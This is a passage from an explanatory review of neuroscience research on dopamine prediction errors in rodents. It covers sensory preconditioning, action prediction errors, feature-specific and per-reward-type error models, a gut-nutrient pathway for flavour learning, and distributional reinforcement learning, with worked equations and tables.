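3. The experimenter plays A and C without food and measures how long the rat spends at the food cup.

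Rats spend more time there during A than during C, although neither sound has ever come right before food. They must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B and later combined this with what they learned about B.

A simple TD learner can't do this. In the first stage every value is zero, so the error when B follows A is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and the learner stores nothing. In the second stage the value of B rises to 1, but A isn't presented, so its value doesn't change. In the test A still has a value of zero, like C.

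*Preconditioned cues have no value* reports one set of experiments in which A did not acquire value. Costa and colleagues note that a sound trained in this way doesn't act as a reward in its own right, even though the rat goes to the food cup when it hears it. The rat seems to treat A as information about what is coming.

The later outcome can also be unpleasant. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) presented rats with two neutral cues as a pair, then gave them a mild foot shock after the second cue. The rats then feared the first cue too. Drugs that blocked either D1 or D2 receptors weakened this learning when given before the neutral pairings, so dopamine matters even when the animal has nothing to gain or lose. But a drug acts for much longer than a cue lasts, so dopamine might only keep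 the brain in a state where it can learn.

Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, controlled the timing more closely. They adapted Kamin's blocking design to neutral cues. Rats first learned that cue A leads to cue X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats normally learned little about C. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons as X began, the rats did learn that C leads to X. After X was later paired with food, they went to the food cup when they heard C. In another experiment, silencing the neurons during the transition between two cues prevented normal learning about the pair. Steinberg and colleagues had used a similar design, with sugar water in place of the neutral cue X.

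The artificial burst could instead have worked as a reward prediction error and given C some value, and a valued cue might also send a rat to the food cup. A follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested this with two experiments. In one, a cue trained with artificial bursts sent rats to the food cup but did not become rewarding in itself. The other used the fact that, in sensory preconditioning, rats respond more to A after a dozen pairings of A and B than after 48. Extra bursts should make the rats respond more if each burst adds value, but should bring on the decline sooner if bursts strengthen the link between the sounds. The decline came sooner.

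These tests are good evidence that a rat can learn from a dopamine burst which events follow which, but they don't rule out that animals also learn value from bursts. In the experiments by Menegas and colleagues, mice more often chose a water port where their ventral dopamine fibres had been stimulated. Perhaps the same kind of burst strengthens whichever connections are active when it arrives, so the mouse learns about an action in one task and the rat learns about a sound in another.

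### Telling error from novelty

Stimulation experiments show what an artificial dopamine burst can do, while Costa and colleagues measured the dopamine that 14 rats released naturally during all three stages. They recorded from the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, a part of the upper striatum nearer the midline.

In the first stage, each sound raised dopamine, at first by about the same amount. The responses shrank over 12 pairings, as a novelty signal would, but the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C, shrank faster and further. The researchers varied which sound played which role, so loudness or pitch could not explain the difference.

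B and D also differed from A and C in always coming second, and perhaps any sound that follows another produces less dopamine. Costa and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, recording only from the accumbens:

- In five rats, they reversed the order partway through a session, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had heard these sounds many times. The responses to A and C began to shrink.
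- In six rats, they kept the order but exchanged the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. All four sounds were familiar and each kept its usual place. Dopamine still rose in response to the second sounds.

The exchange is the more telling result because a sound suppressed only because it came second, or because it had lost its novelty, should have stayed suppressed. The exchange also helps answer a subtler objection, that new sounds have some value to a rat because they might carry useful information. If so, A could learn to predict the value of hearing B, and an ordinary value error would shrink at B. But B and D were equally familiar, so exchanging them should have left any such value unchanged.

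Still, the response to the exchange was slow, building up over one to three seconds, whereas the usual response peaked within one. Costa and colleagues suggest that the rats needed time to recognise the wrong sound. The researchers also never left out an expected second sound, so the experiment can't show whether dopamine dips when an expected neutral event fails to happen. A signal that rises with any violated prediction would fit these results just as well as a signed error like those in the flavour table.

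When food arrived in the second stage, the same recording sites showed reward prediction errors. In the accumbens, the response to the food shrank while the response to B grew. The dorsomedial striatum showed the same changes, but they were weaker and slower. Each recording combined dopamine from many fibres, however, so the same neurons did not necessarily carry both kinds of error.

In the final test, six control rats went to the food cup more during A than during C, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds were similar. Earlier recordings from single neurons had found a stronger response to A. In eight other rats, Costa and colleagues switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex before the test. These rats no longer favoured A, and their accumbens response to A was smaller, while their responses to the other sounds were about normal. Costa and colleagues infer that the similar responses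 to A and C depended on different information. That is possible, but a larger response to A would have been more direct evidence.

Schultz interprets the earlier single-neuron result as a reward prediction error, in which A predicts food during the final test through its link with B. The classic account would then still explain the final test, provided the brain can infer values as well as store them. This interpretation doesn't explain why dopamine tracked the order of the sounds in the first stage, before any of them had led to food.

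### An error that builds habits

Animals also predict their own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that heard a rapid mixture of tones and had to turn one way for mostly high tones and the other way for mostly low ones. A correct choice earned 2 microlitres of water. The theory they tested defines an action prediction error as

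APE = a − A(s)

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse takes, and A(s) is how strongly the situation s, such as a high tone, predicts that action. After each action, A(s) rises by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is 0.5 and A(s) starts at 0, the errors for a mouse that keeps turning left at high tones are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Reward doesn't appear in the equation, so the link between the tone and the turn grows stronger whether or not the mouse gets water.

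Dopamine in the tail of the striatum behaved much like this error. It rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, and rose more for larger turns. The response shrank as mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced the usual sound, the familiar turn produced a larger response again, though white noise alone produced none. Tripling the water reward or leaving it out had no significant effect in the tail, while dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error.

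The researchers excluded eight mice whose supposed tail recordings showed responses to reward, and this exclusion could itself have made the tail look unresponsive to value. They checked six of those brains and found that the fibre had missed the tail in every one. A larger limitation is that task events explained only about 5.5 percent of the variation in tail dopamine over a whole session, compared with 31 percent in the ventral striatum. Some of the unexplained variation presumably came from activity between trials, when the mice were free to do other things.

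To test whether mice learn from the signal, Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated tail dopamine on one side of the brain, just as the mouse was about to choose, on trials where the sound called for a turn away from that side. Over the session, the mice developed a bias toward that choice. The light didn't change the choice on the trial when it came on, so it wasn't simply pushing the mouse to turn. Three further results narrow down what the signal teaches:

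- Stimulating the tail when the mouse reached the water port had no effect on later choices.
- Stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice had no effect either. But when mice could choose freely between ports, ventral stimulation made them favour the stimulated port, and tail stimulation did not.
- Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation.

Mice that lost dopamine in the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate as healthy mice. Yet an action error can't teach the task alone. In simulations, a learner with only this error kept repeating its initial random choices, while one with only a reward error learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. The reward error first made the correct choice more common, and the action error then strengthened that choice because it was common.

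The mice showed the same division of labour. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once mice were right more than about 65 percent of the time. The tail seems to take over a behaviour after reward has selected it, which could explain why habits outlast the rewards that produced them. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the equivalent region in primates, where links between a stimulus and an action lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

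Researchers have also found threat signals in the tail, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw dopamine rise there in the same mice when a dark shape expanded overhead. They suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons may supply the region, one for threat and one for movement. This might also explain why stimulation drove mice away from a port in Menegas and colleagues' experiment but was not aversive in Greenstreet and colleagues' experiment, if the two experiments activated the groups in different proportions. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation.

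### One general error or several separate ones

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, propose that dopamine signals errors about both sensory events and reward. Their theory keeps the form of the TD equation but applies it to each feature of the world, such as a sound or a flavour:

δⱼ = xⱼ + γ Mⱼ(next) − Mⱼ(now)

Here xⱼ is 1 when feature j is present and 0 when it isn't, and Mⱼ is how much of that feature the animal expects from now on, with later occurrences counting for less. The brain calculates the value of a situation by multiplying the expected amount of each feature by that feature's current worth and adding up the results.

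This accounts for sensory preconditioning. With γ at 0.9, a rat that has heard A before B many times expects 0.9 of B when it hears A. A is worth nothing while B is worth nothing. If B then comes with food and its worth rises to 1, A is immediately worth 0.9, without another pairing of A and B. Gardner and colleagues place such a learner between one that stores only values and one that searches a full map of the world. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025), a review of studies in rats and people, similarly concludes that brief dopamine signals carry more than a single summary of value.

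It is unclear how the receiving circuits identify what an error is about. If the brain added up the flavour errors when vanilla replaced chocolate, the −1 for the missing chocolate and the +1 for the unexpected vanilla would cancel, yet the neurons that Takahashi and colleagues recorded did respond. Positive errors might outweigh negative ones because a neuron's firing rate can rise further than it can fall, but the resulting burst wouldn't identify the flavour. The pattern across many neurons might identify it, if the receiving circuits can distinguish such patterns. Alternatively, the dopamine signal might carry only the size of the error, while the connections that were just active supply the content, as in the 1997 model. Dopamine could then still be a broadcast, but of an error about much more than reward.

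The action experiments favour separate pathways. A large, unexpected change in the amount of water given as a reward affected dopamine in the ventral striatum but not in the tail of the striatum, and stimulating the two regions taught the mice different things. The tail's lack of response means that it doesn't fit the neuroscientist Sandeep Robert Datta's suggestion, made to The Transmitter, that dopamine seems to signal "errors in general". A general theory can explain this result only if each region receives a different selection of errors.

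Costa and colleagues accept that the content of dopamine signals varies between regions. They also recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a region that other researchers link to habits, but left it out of their analysis because dopamine there seemed to follow individual movements more than the sounds or food. Reward and action could therefore have separate pathways even if reward and sensory errors are mixed inside the accumbens. There is good evidence that single neurons combine errors about the amount and flavour of a reward. For neutral sounds, the evidence comes from dopamine release pooled across many fibres, so two groups of fibres that end in the same place could still carry the reward and sensory errors separately.

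## Separate errors for task features and kinds of reward, since 2019

### Tuned cells in a virtual maze

To find out whether each dopamine neuron carries several signals or different neurons carry one each, researchers have to record from many individual neurons while an animal does a task with several things to track.

In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) trained 20 mice to run on a floating ball while a screen around them showed a T-shaped maze. As a mouse ran down the stem of the T, white towers appeared briefly on its left and right. It got a drop of water if it then turned toward the side with more towers; otherwise, it heard a tone and had to wait three seconds. The mice chose correctly on about 78 percent of trials.

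The researchers filmed the activity of 303 dopamine neurons, nearly all in the VTA, through an implanted lens. They identified the neurons genetically, so they did not leave out cells that ignored reward, as Bayer and Glimcher had. The neurons responded to many different things:

| What the neuron's activity depended on | Share of the 303 neurons |
|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration or direction of view | 45% |
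| Whether the previous trial had brought water | 31% |
| Position in the maze | 30% |
| Towers | 25% |
| Whether the mouse was about to choose correctly | 23% |
| Water at the end of the trial | 77% |

The first five rows describe activity in the stem of the maze, before any water. Even neurons that responded to the same thing could differ. For example, some became more active as the mouse moved further along the stem, and others became less active. At the end of the trial, these differences mostly disappeared, and most neurons responded more to water than to its absence. On average, the response to water was a little larger when the towers had been nearly balanced or the mouse had failed the previous trial. A reward prediction error should behave this way, because the mouse had less reason to expect water on those trials.

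The neurons fell into five groups, each most strongly influenced by a different variable while the mouse was in the stem of the maze, and neighbouring neurons in the VTA tended to belong to the same group. Because neurons in different parts of the VTA project to different places, Engelhard and colleagues expect each target to receive information about reward but only some of the other information.

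The neurons still had a lot in common. The researchers' measurements of the task and the mouse's behaviour explained about 26 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. When they added the activity of the other neurons recorded at the same time, the figure rose to 51 percent. Eshel and colleagues had seen similar shared fluctuations. The neurons may therefore combine specialised responses with a signal that many of them share.

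### One error, divided by feature

Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the study, told The Transmitter that he had first assumed an ordinary reward prediction error would explain the recordings, but it didn't. In 2024, Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues published a revised theory, the feature-specific reward prediction error model, which starts from the observation that no dopamine neuron receives input from the entire brain.

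In the classic theory, value reaches the dopamine neurons as a single number. But the mouse has to work that number out from what it knows, such as how far it has run and how many towers it has seen on each side. Each of these is a feature, φ (phi). The simplest way to get a value from N features is to give each one a weight, w, and add them up:

V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N

If a dopamine neuron receives only feature i, it can compute only that feature's part of the TD error:

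δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ (γ φᵢ(next) − φᵢ(now))

Every neuron gets an equal share of the reward, r/N. The errors of all N neurons sum to r + γ V(next) − V(now), the original TD error.

Suppose there are just two neurons, γ is 1 and the water is worth 1. The first neuron follows the mouse's position, which has a weight of 0.4. The second follows how strongly the towers favour one side, which has a weight of 0.6. Both features start at 0, reach 1 by the end of an easy trial and go back to 0 after the outcome.

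| Event | Error of the position neuron | Error of the tower neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse runs the length of the stem | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Towers pile up on one side | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Water arrives | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| No water arrives | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |

In the stem, each neuron responds only to its own feature. At the end, water raises both errors by 0.5 compared with no water. Engelhard and colleagues found this combination. Fully expected water also leaves small errors of opposite sign, which cancel when summed, so an average over many neurons would look like the classic error even though the single neurons do not.

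What the mouse learns depends on how much the errors mix as dopamine spreads through the striatum. If they mix completely, every connection receives their sum, and the mouse learns exactly what it would have learned from a single broadcast error, even though the neurons send many different errors about one reward.

If the errors stay partly separate, different regions could learn from different features. That might make learning easier, because each region would track fewer features. Blocking would also be weaker between cues with separate errors, so blocking between a light and a sound suggests that sight and hearing share at least some of their error.

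### How well the model fits

To avoid picking the features by hand, the researchers trained an artificial network to steer through the same virtual maze. The network received the video images and learned from reward alone, without any recordings from mice. It reached 80 percent correct after roughly 130,000 trials. The researchers then used the 64 units that fed into its value estimate as the features and calculated an error for each.

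Some of the 64 errors depended on position, others on the direction of view or on towers on one side, and nearly all responded similarly to reward. This pattern resembles the mouse data, except in the timing of the responses to towers. But almost any model with varied inputs would produce varied responses, so the resemblance is fairly weak support for this one.

A better test checks whether a neuron responds only to the sight of a tower or carries a share of a reward error. A new tower on the side that already has more towers makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly and get water, while one on the other side makes this less likely. A purely visual response should be the same for both, but a share of the reward error should be larger for a tower on the leading side. When the researchers reanalysed the mouse recordings, they found that tower-sensitive neurons responded much more strongly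 to towers on the leading side.

The model also predicts that neurons will differ in how much a trial's difficulty affects their response to water, because each subtracts only its own share of the expected value. The recorded neurons did differ widely, although noise would also make them differ. A third prediction, still untested, is that mouse dopamine neurons carry traces of the pattern on the maze walls, which repeated every 43 centimetres and had no bearing on reward. Such traces appeared in the network's errors. Testing for them in mice requires recordings in which the mouse's direction of view stays fixed.

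Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objected in The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively. The model reproduces the kinds of response that mice show, but it does not predict how strongly a given neuron will respond to a given event. Its features also come from an artificial network, and the mouse may use different ones.

A stricter test would compare dopamine neurons with the circuits that send them input. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* offers some support for the model. It reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, a region that receives input from the visual cortex and responds to sights even before training. The model would predict this match if that part of the striatum sends input to those neurons. But the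 responses could also come from the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, in which case they would provide little evidence for or against the model.

Activity related to movement is harder to explain. Dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum respond when a mouse chooses the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Lee, Mattar and colleagues, including Daw and Witten, had earlier tested whether this response could be a reward prediction error for one particular action. They rejected the idea because the activity seemed to reflect the direction of the movement itself. Daw, Witten and their colleagues therefore offer the feature model mainly as an account of differences between neighbouring neurons in the VTA. The model gives every neuron an equal share of the reward, so it can't by itself explain why dopamine in the tail of the striatum hardly responds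 to water.

Responses to reward are not always uniform either. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 identified neurons in 30 mice that had learned that a tone predicted a reward. Only 16 encoded the reward, while 17 encoded licking and 8 encoded other movements. The classic theory partly explains the low number for reward, since a fully expected reward should produce no error.

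The differences between regions are a bigger problem for it. Avvisati and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine fibres in four parts of the striatum in four mice. Fibres in the two outer parts responded strongly to the expected reward, while those in the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the accumbens barely responded. Only the weak responses fit a reward prediction error. Unlike Engelhard and colleagues, they also saw no sign of similar neurons clustering in the midbrain, and a neuron's probable target was a better guide to its firing than its location. But they had only 52 neurons, compared with 303 in the Engelhard study, so they could have missed weak clustering.

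### A value for each kind of reward

Water was the only reward in the maze, so the recordings from it could show how neurons divide an error about water but not whether food has an error of its own. The *Reward Bases* model, by Beren Millidge, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues, gives each kind of reward a separate value and a separate error:

δ_food = r_food + γ V_food(next) − V_food(now)

δ_water = r_water + γ V_water(next) − V_water(now)

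When the animal has to choose, it weights the values by its current needs and adds them:

V = hunger × V_food + thirst × V_water

The feature model divides an error by the task features that predicted the reward, and the parts always add up to the same total. *Reward Bases* instead divides it by the kind of reward, and the total changes with the animal's needs.

Suppose a rat can press one of two levers. Lever A gives food worth 4 to a fully hungry rat and water worth 1 to a fully thirsty one. Lever B gives food worth 1 and water worth 3. The rat has learned all four values.

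| Hunger | Thirst | Value of lever A | Value of lever B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When the rat goes from hungry to thirsty, the value of lever A immediately drops from 4 to 1 and the rat switches to lever B, even though it has not yet pressed either lever while thirsty.

A learner that stores one number per option was only slow to switch between the two spouts, but with the levers it can get stuck. If it learned while hungry, it has stored 4 for lever A and 1 for lever B. Once it is thirsty, the number for lever A falls toward 1 but never below it, so a learner that always picks the higher number will keep pressing lever A and never discover that lever B is now worth 3. It would discover this only if it sometimes tried the lever with the lower number.

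Rats can make this kind of switch even when the outcome used to be unpleasant. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, and the rats kept away from it. When the researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt, the rats approached the lever straight away, before tasting the salt in their new state. A learner that had stored only "bad" would have had to taste the salt again before it approached the lever. In the model, the need for salt changed from negative to positive while the stored amount of salt stayed the same.

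This doesn't prove that the brain uses the *Reward Bases* equations. A rat would behave the same way if it remembered which outcome follows which lever and then worked out how much it wanted that outcome. Sensory preconditioning shows that rats can make such inferences. The model's main attraction is that it gets the same flexibility from a simple weighted sum. Millidge and colleagues think an evolutionarily old circuit that includes the striatum could compute this sum.

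### Looking for food errors and water errors

Dopamine also changes when an animal has had enough of one reward. In 2016 Papageorgiou and colleagues let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution, then measured dopamine in the accumbens core while the rats chose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just filled up on. After they had filled up on food, it also rose for the sugar solution. When the rats were hungry again, the earlier pattern returned.

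A single value that the rats could revise only slowly would not explain changes this fast and selective. But the results do not show that dopamine carries separate errors. In the equations above, the food error doesn't depend on hunger, so a neuron that sent this error unchanged would respond to unexpected food just as strongly after a large meal. The drop in dopamine means that need affects the signal before it reaches the accumbens. Need could scale each separate error, or the brain could weight the values by need, add them, and then send one error about the total. The experiment with food and water tones by Mamaligas and colleagues also leaves both possibilities open.

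Recordings from single neurons can help to decide whether the brain learns from one reward currency or many prediction-error signals. *Reward Bases* reanalysed the juice and banana recordings and found that some neurons responded more to signals for food and others more to signals for drink, in addition to any effect of overall value.

This could fit with Lak and colleagues' finding of a single combined value in the same neurons if most neurons follow the total value but lean toward one kind of reward. With so few neurons, it is hard to know whether that lean is typical. The researchers did not vary hunger and thirst separately, which would have shown whether food-leaning neurons change with hunger and drink-leaning ones with thirst.

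The brain could still learn separate values from neurons that each carry a mixture of errors. Suppose one neuron sends 0.8 of the food error plus 0.2 of the water error, and another sends the reverse. Surprise food worth 1 then produces signals of 0.8 and 0.2, while surprise water worth 1 produces 0.2 and 0.8. A circuit that receives the two signals separately can tell food from water. If the signals mix before they reach the circuit, it receives an average of 0.5 in both cases and cannot tell them apart. This mixing, which also makes the feature model equivalent to a single broadcast, would prevent *Reward Bases* from learning separate values, at least in any region where the mixing is complete.

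Stronger evidence for separate signals comes from the period after an animal swallows. Grove and colleagues had already found that the VTA responds separately to food and water during this period.

### A pathway that links flavours to nutrients

An animal tastes food immediately, but its gut takes longer to measure the calories. A study in *Nature* from Zachary Knight's laboratory found a dopamine pathway that connects the taste with the calories, as The Transmitter reports in *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026). *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a preprint by Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, describes the experiments in detail.

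The researchers gave mice two flavoured drinks. When a mouse licked one, a tube delivered sugar directly into its stomach. Licking the other delivered water the same way. After six days, normal mice's preference for the flavour paired with sugar had risen from 35 to 81 percent. Mice whose VTA dopamine neurons the researchers had silenced during training ended at 53 percent, about where they began. The silencing did not reduce how much they ate of foods whose calories they already knew.

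Recordings showed that dopamine began to rise in part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict, about 48 seconds after liquid food began to enter the stomach by infusion. It stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. The infusion had no such effect in the ventral or dorsal striatum. During normal drinking, accumbens dopamine peaked almost at once and then fell, while amygdala dopamine climbed over the first minute and stayed up. Only 11 percent of VTA dopamine neurons responded to nutrients in the stomach, which helps explain how averaging over the whole region could miss their response.

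Grove, Hakimi and colleagues then replaced the sugar with light stimulation of dopamine fibres. Mice licked calorie-free flavoured drinks, and 20 seconds later the researchers stimulated the fibres in one of several brain regions. This delayed stimulation made mice prefer the preceding flavour when it was in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, but not when it was in the accumbens. Stimulating the accumbens while mice were eating or drinking made them consume more, an effect not seen with the amygdala site. Mice would not work to switch on the amygdala stimulation, so it seems to change what a flavour is worth without being rewarding on its own.

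These results are much harder than the maze responses to explain as shares of one reward error. If all the signals mixed into a common total, the mice should have learned to prefer the flavour after stimulation at either site. The pathway also supports only some kinds of flavour learning. Mice without VTA dopamine activity learned as well as normal mice to avoid a flavour that was followed by a nausea-inducing injection. Those injections raised dopamine in the rear of the basolateral amygdala but not in the front.

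The recordings don't establish that the nutrient signal is a prediction error. A food error in the *Reward Bases* model should fade once the mouse has learned how many calories a flavour brings, and turn negative if the calories don't arrive. In the recordings, dopamine followed nutrients for minutes at a time, much as dopamine in the tail of the striatum followed a monster that stayed in view. A signal that only tracked calories could still be a teaching signal if the circuits receiving it subtracted the expected amount. Silencing the neurons reduced eating on the first day that a flavour came with more calories than before, which suggests a role for expectation but doesn't show what the neurons encode.

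Liquid food in the stomach raised the dopamine sensor's signal by about 18 percent in the left basolateral amygdala and 5 percent in the right. The researchers also reanalysed brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake, and found dopamine release in the front part of the left basolateral amygdala after the drink. This is consistent with the same pathway existing in people, but nobody has tested whether this dopamine teaches them to like a flavour.

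Slow feedback also makes credit assignment difficult, because the flavour may be gone by the time the gut responds. For animals to learn about nutrients, the flavour and the gut's response apparently have to overlap. Mice did not learn to prefer a flavour if the nutrient infusion came at a separate time, and many neurons in the front part of the basolateral amygdala respond to both sweet tastes and nutrients in the gut. Animals can learn about toxins after much longer delays. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025) proposes that the brain bridges such gaps by reactivating its representation of the flavour when the feedback arrives.

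## Neurons that predict a range of rewards, since 2020

Dopamine neurons could also send different errors about a single kind of reward. Suppose one neuron predicts 2 drops of water and another predicts 8. A drink of 5 drops is then better than the first neuron predicted and worse than the second predicted. The idea that dopamine neurons differ in this way came from AI research.

### Learning the spread as well as the average

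The value in the TD equation is an average. If one cue always brings 5 drops and another brings either 0 or 10 with equal chance, both have a value of 5, and a learner that stores only values can't tell them apart. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner should instead store the whole distribution, meaning the possible total future rewards and how likely each is. Researchers call this distributional reinforcement learning. An algorithm built on this idea achieved the best results of its time on a set of Atari video games.

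Predicting the distribution of rewards helps even a program that still picks the action with the highest average. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives the usual explanation, which is that the network learns to detect more differences between situations. To predict distributions, it must distinguish situations with the same average reward but different distributions, which predicting only averages doesn't require.

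In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation with a simple task. Networks saw pictures of dogs and birds and predicted the reward that would follow. Birds always brought a reward of 1, and dogs brought −1 or 3 with equal chance, so both were worth 1 on average. After 1,000 rounds, dogs began to bring 3 every time. The distributional network adjusted much faster than the ordinary one, because it had already learned to tell dogs from birds. When the researchers replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at the moment of the change, most of this advantage disappeared.

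The benefit of distributional reinforcement learning may be specific to deep networks. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that nearly all the experimental support comes from these networks, and that it is unclear whether simpler learners benefit.

### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

With a small change, the TD rule can learn a distribution of rewards. The learner keeps many predictions of the same reward, each with two learning rates, a+ and a−. A prediction rises by a+ times the size of the error when the reward is better than predicted, and falls by a− times the size of the error when it is worse.

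Suppose a cue comes before a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance. A prediction V stops drifting when the average push upward equals the average push downward:

½ × a+ × (10 − V) = ½ × a− × (V − 0)

Solving for V gives

V = 10 × a+ / (a+ + a−)

| a+ | a− | a+ / (a+ + a−) | Prediction settles at | Change after a reward of 10 | Change after a reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
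| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8 | +0.16 | −0.16 |

If the reward is always 5, all three predictions settle at 5, because any prediction above or below 5 moves toward it. The learner can therefore tell the certain reward from the gamble by how far apart its predictions are. The prediction of 8 is optimistic only in that it leans toward the better of the actual outcomes, and no prediction goes above 10.

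If a reward of 6 then follows the gamble cue, the three errors are +4, +1 and −2. In the brain, the same drink would make some dopamine neurons fire more and others fire less, which can't happen if they all send the same error.

The points where these predictions settle are called expectiles, and the ordinary average is the expectile with a ratio of 0.5. Another version of the algorithm uses only the direction of each error, not its size, so its predictions settle at quantiles. For example, if a+ is three times as large as a−, a prediction settles at the amount that exceeds three quarters of the rewards.

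Learning is more complicated when rewards are several steps away. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an animal gets nothing or goes on to the gamble between 0 and 10, giving it a one in four chance of 10. Before the toss, a prediction with a ratio of 0.8 should settle at about 5.7. If it learned from its own prediction of 8 for the gamble, it would settle at 6.4, because the optimism would count twice. The algorithm avoids this by learning from a prediction picked at random from the whole set. Dabney and colleagues suggest that scattered connections between neurons could do something similar in the brain.

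### Forty neurons and seven amounts of water

Dabney and colleagues looked for optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the recordings that Eshel and colleagues had used to argue for a shared response. In the task with seven unpredictable amounts of water, each neuron should have a reversal point, the amount at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. If all the neurons use the same prediction, they should have the same reversal point.

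The 40 dopamine neurons had very different reversal points. Some reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. A drink of 5 microlitres raised firing significantly in 13 neurons and lowered it significantly in 10. The same was true within one mouse, where firing rose in 6 of 16 neurons and fell in 5. The differences were fairly stable, since reversal points estimated from a random half of the trials correlated with those estimated from the other half (R = 0.58).

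Eshel and colleagues found one shared curve in the same recordings, largely because the two groups measured different parts of the response. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds after the water arrived, when the neurons fired in a burst regardless of the amount. A shared curve explained 80 percent of the variance in the responses when those milliseconds were included, but only 40 percent when they were left out. This fits Schultz's account, in which an unselective burst comes first and the reward error follows. It also means that the evidence for different predictions depends on treating the early burst as something other than the error.

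In the second task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. If all the neurons share one prediction, the response to the 50 percent odour should lie at the same point between the other two responses in every neuron. In 10 of the 31 dopamine neurons recorded, it was significantly closer to the response to the 90 percent odour, and in 9 it was significantly closer to the response to the 10 percent odour. Chance alone would produce about 3 significant cases.

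The differences in optimism between neurons don't seem to come from the mice expecting more water on some days than on others, even though the researchers recorded most of the neurons on different days. A neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked before the water came, and four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed in optimism.

The most specific prediction is that a neuron with a high reversal point should respond steeply to rewards above that point and weakly to rewards below it. This follows if a neuron's firing reflects the two learning rates, since the prediction that settled at 8 in the example had a large a+ and a small a−. Dabney and colleagues measured each neuron's slopes above and below its reversal point and found this relationship (p = 0.00008). It is stronger evidence than the reversal points alone, because several simpler models can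 also produce apparent differences in reversal points. One such model gives each neuron a fixed offset, a limit on its firing and some random noise. In simulations, it produced these apparent differences, but the relationship between reversal points and slopes was the opposite of the predicted one.

Finally, the researchers tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. They treated each reversal point as an expectile and used the slopes to work out which expectile it was. Then they searched for the distribution that best fitted the whole set. The result had several peaks, in roughly the same places as the real distribution's. A simulated learner with one shared prediction produced nothing like it, and when the researchers distorted the neurons' slope ratios, the match became much worse. The analysis combined neurons from several mice, though, so it doesn't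 show that any one mouse's neurons encoded the whole distribution.

### Other reasons for neurons to differ

The same pattern could arise if dopamine neurons simply split the reporting of rewards among them. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) asked how a limited number of neurons, with a limited number of spikes, could convey the most information about the reward just received. They assumed that each neuron's firing follows an S-shaped curve that is flat for small rewards, steep for medium ones and flat again for large ones.

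The best arrangement spreads the steep parts of the neurons' response curves across the range of rewards, with more of them where rewards are common. A neuron that responds only to large rewards rarely fires much, so it can have a higher maximum rate without using more spikes on average.

This also explains the relationship between slopes and reversal points. If two neurons have the same resting rate but different maximum rates, the resting rate lies near the top of the curve for the neuron with the low maximum, so its firing can fall more steeply than it can rise. For the neuron with the high maximum, the resting rate lies near the bottom, and the reverse is true. Neurons with high reversal points then appear to learn quickly from better-than-expected rewards, even if they have no separate learning rates.

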